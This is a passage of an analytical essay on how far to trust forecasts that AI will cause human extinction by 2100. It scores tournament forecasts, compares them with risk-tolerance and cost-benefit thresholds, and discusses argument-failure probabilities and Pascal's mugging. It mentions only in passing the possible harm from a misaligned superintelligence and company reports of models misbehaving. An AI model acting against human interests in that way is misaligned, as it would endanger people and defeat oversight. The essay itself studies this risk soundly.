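Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that were settled within two years and had plenty of precedents, neither of which is true of extinction by AI. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly, because people find out very slowly whether they were right. Even the final result will hardly help to judge between the forecasts. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving to 2100 and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

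Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

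| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by considerably more. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in a newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

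The evidence is too weak to conclude that we should also believe the experts about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found practically no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI was.

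Underestimating AI progress gives the superforecasters a reason to raise their figure, since their estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. But it gives them little reason to go as high as 20 per cent, because the sceptics in the smaller project already expected powerful AI this century and their median was still 0.12 per cent.

The sample of experts also had problems. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to consider strange ideas. But the movement's influence does not fully explain the experts' 3 per cent estimate. In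 the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, though most of the researchers invited did not reply.

Another reader pointed out that the wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone used to percentages may regard 1 per cent as the smallest respectable answer. An employee of the institute replied that people who work with probabilities were probably less affected. That is plausible, but it matters how much less. On a logarithmic scale, an effect a hundredth as large would be harmless, while one half as large would still change an estimate a thousandfold. The difference between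 0.1 and 0.4 per cent is therefore too small to rely on.

### What a 0.4 per cent risk amounts to

If we take the superforecasters at their word and round their figure to 0.4 per cent, the expected number of deaths is

0.004 × 8 billion = 32 million

The figure of 32 million deaths is an average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will not cause extinction by 2100 at 99.6 per cent. The average loss is still about twice the 15 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimated for the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

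*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the upper limit and about fifty times the broadly acceptable level. The AI experts' 3 per cent comes to 1 in 2,600 a year, well above the upper limit.

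These limits apply to the risk to one person. For a single industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, the regulator regards an annual risk above 1 in 5,000 as intolerable. The superforecasters' figure is a quarter of that, but for an event that would kill 160 million times as many people.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or about 1 in 8 million a year, which is small enough to accept by the same regulator's standard for individuals. Their forecasts therefore give good support to the more modest claim that AI will not kill us all in the next few years, but hardly any to the claim that we can ignore the risk altogether.

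A risk can also be negligible if nothing we could do about it would be worth the cost. Suppose a government could remove one hundredth of the risk by spending £1 billion. If the risk is 0.4 per cent, this saves 320,000 lives on average, at about £3,000 each. British officials usually consider about £2 million a reasonable price for preventing one death on the roads, so the money would be well spent. If the risk is one in ten million, which was Ng's estimate for the century, the same money saves eight lives on average, at £125 million each, and would be better spent on something else. The break-even point is a risk of about one in 160,000.

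Nobody knows whether £1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of the risk. If it removed only a ten-thousandth, the break-even point would be about 1 in 1,600, and the superforecasters' figure would still be six times that. A sceptic who shares Littman's doubts about early safety work could reasonably argue that the money would achieve even less. But the case for inaction would then depend on the work being ineffective rather than on the risk being small.

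### When the argument may be wrong

Sceptics whose estimates are far lower than 0.4 per cent usually rely on an argument that catastrophe is impossible or very nearly so. As Bostrom says, we then have to allow for a flaw in the argument. The rule for doing so comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated its probability if the argument is sound, so the full probability is

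P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

where X is the disaster. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1 per cent. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would be the same if the argument had shown, like Loosemore's, that the disaster was logically impossible.

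Five per cent is not a harsh estimate of how often such arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the best journals do, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although a patient's life may depend on it. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction involving one kind of lithium. Arguments about what a superintelligence would do lack the tested theories and good data that all these people had.

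The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and it may still be tiny. Before an American particle collider started up in 2000, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation, relying partly on natural collisions in space, which seemed to be harmless. Five years later Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this kind of reasoning. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When they allowed for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the earlier limit, so the flaw had made no practical difference.

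If Ng's reasons are mistaken, we could fall back on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent, since they considered many arguments and did not rely entirely on any of them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that he is mistaken, his estimate of 1 in 10 million becomes about 1 in 5,000. For possible error to add no more than 1 in 10 million, his chance of being mistaken would have to be at most 1 in 40,000, and few people are that reliable about anything complicated.

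A physicist speaking at Oxford made the same kind of claim with a much smaller number. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be one in a billion, which is 10³¹ times as large. That is still very small, but it no longer depends on the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate. It depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which needs its own defence.

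### Pascal's mugging

If a possible mistake is enough to make a risk worth worrying about, it may seem that we should worry about everything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to reward you. You have £10 in the wallet and think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth. He then promises you something worth £100 quadrillion. The expected value of handing over the wallet is now £100, so by this calculation you should do it. If you doubt him more, he can offer a larger reward. The reasoning has clearly gone wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where.

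Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection to their rule, that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. The same answer works for the mugger, who might equally well reward people for refusing. It doesn't work for AI, because there are specific reasons to expect harm from a misaligned superintelligence and no matching reasons to expect the same harm from not building one. A sceptic can reply that AI might also save us from other disasters. This is a real consideration, but the sceptic has to argue that it offsets the danger, not assume it.

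The objection is strongest against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future. Bostrom supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if humanity survives. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. Nobody could measure such a small change, or tell whether a research project had lowered the risk by that much or raised it. Refusing to let calculations like this direct public spending is sensible.

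The calculation that gave 32 million deaths, by contrast, counts only people alive today, and its probability is in the range we deal with in ordinary life. People wear seat belts and insure their houses against events less likely than one in 250. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". This is true of the tournament's medians, Adelstein's 2.6 per cent and the 1 in 2,000 in the worked example, but not of Ng's estimate.

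Even a risk of one in ten million is sometimes large enough to act on. Ord and colleagues note that experts put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion a year, or one in ten million a century, which is the same as Ng's figure for AI. Governments still pay for telescopes to look for asteroids, though the telescopes also find smaller ones, which hit more often. The asteroid case differs from AI partly because astronomers can estimate the risk by counting craters and calculating orbits. A lottery company can likewise rely on odds of one in 45 million because it knows how many balls are in the machine. It is reasonable to give very little weight to a probability that is both tiny and little better than a guess, but a poorly supported estimate of one in a thousand or above is a reason to investigate.

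Narayanan and Kapoor object to all such estimates, high or low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, which would also be an existential risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an orbit from a theory, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no theory to predict one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 0.38 per cent as a measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that officials often have only rough, disputed judgements and must still choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers who had no large statistical trials to support them.

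Both points seem right, but if the estimates are too unreliable to justify spending money, they are also too unreliable for the sceptic to use as evidence that the risk is below 1 in 160,000, or whatever level we decide to ignore. The alien invasion is easy to dismiss because nobody has seen any aliens, whereas several companies are trying to build superintelligence and publish reports on how their latest models have misbehaved.
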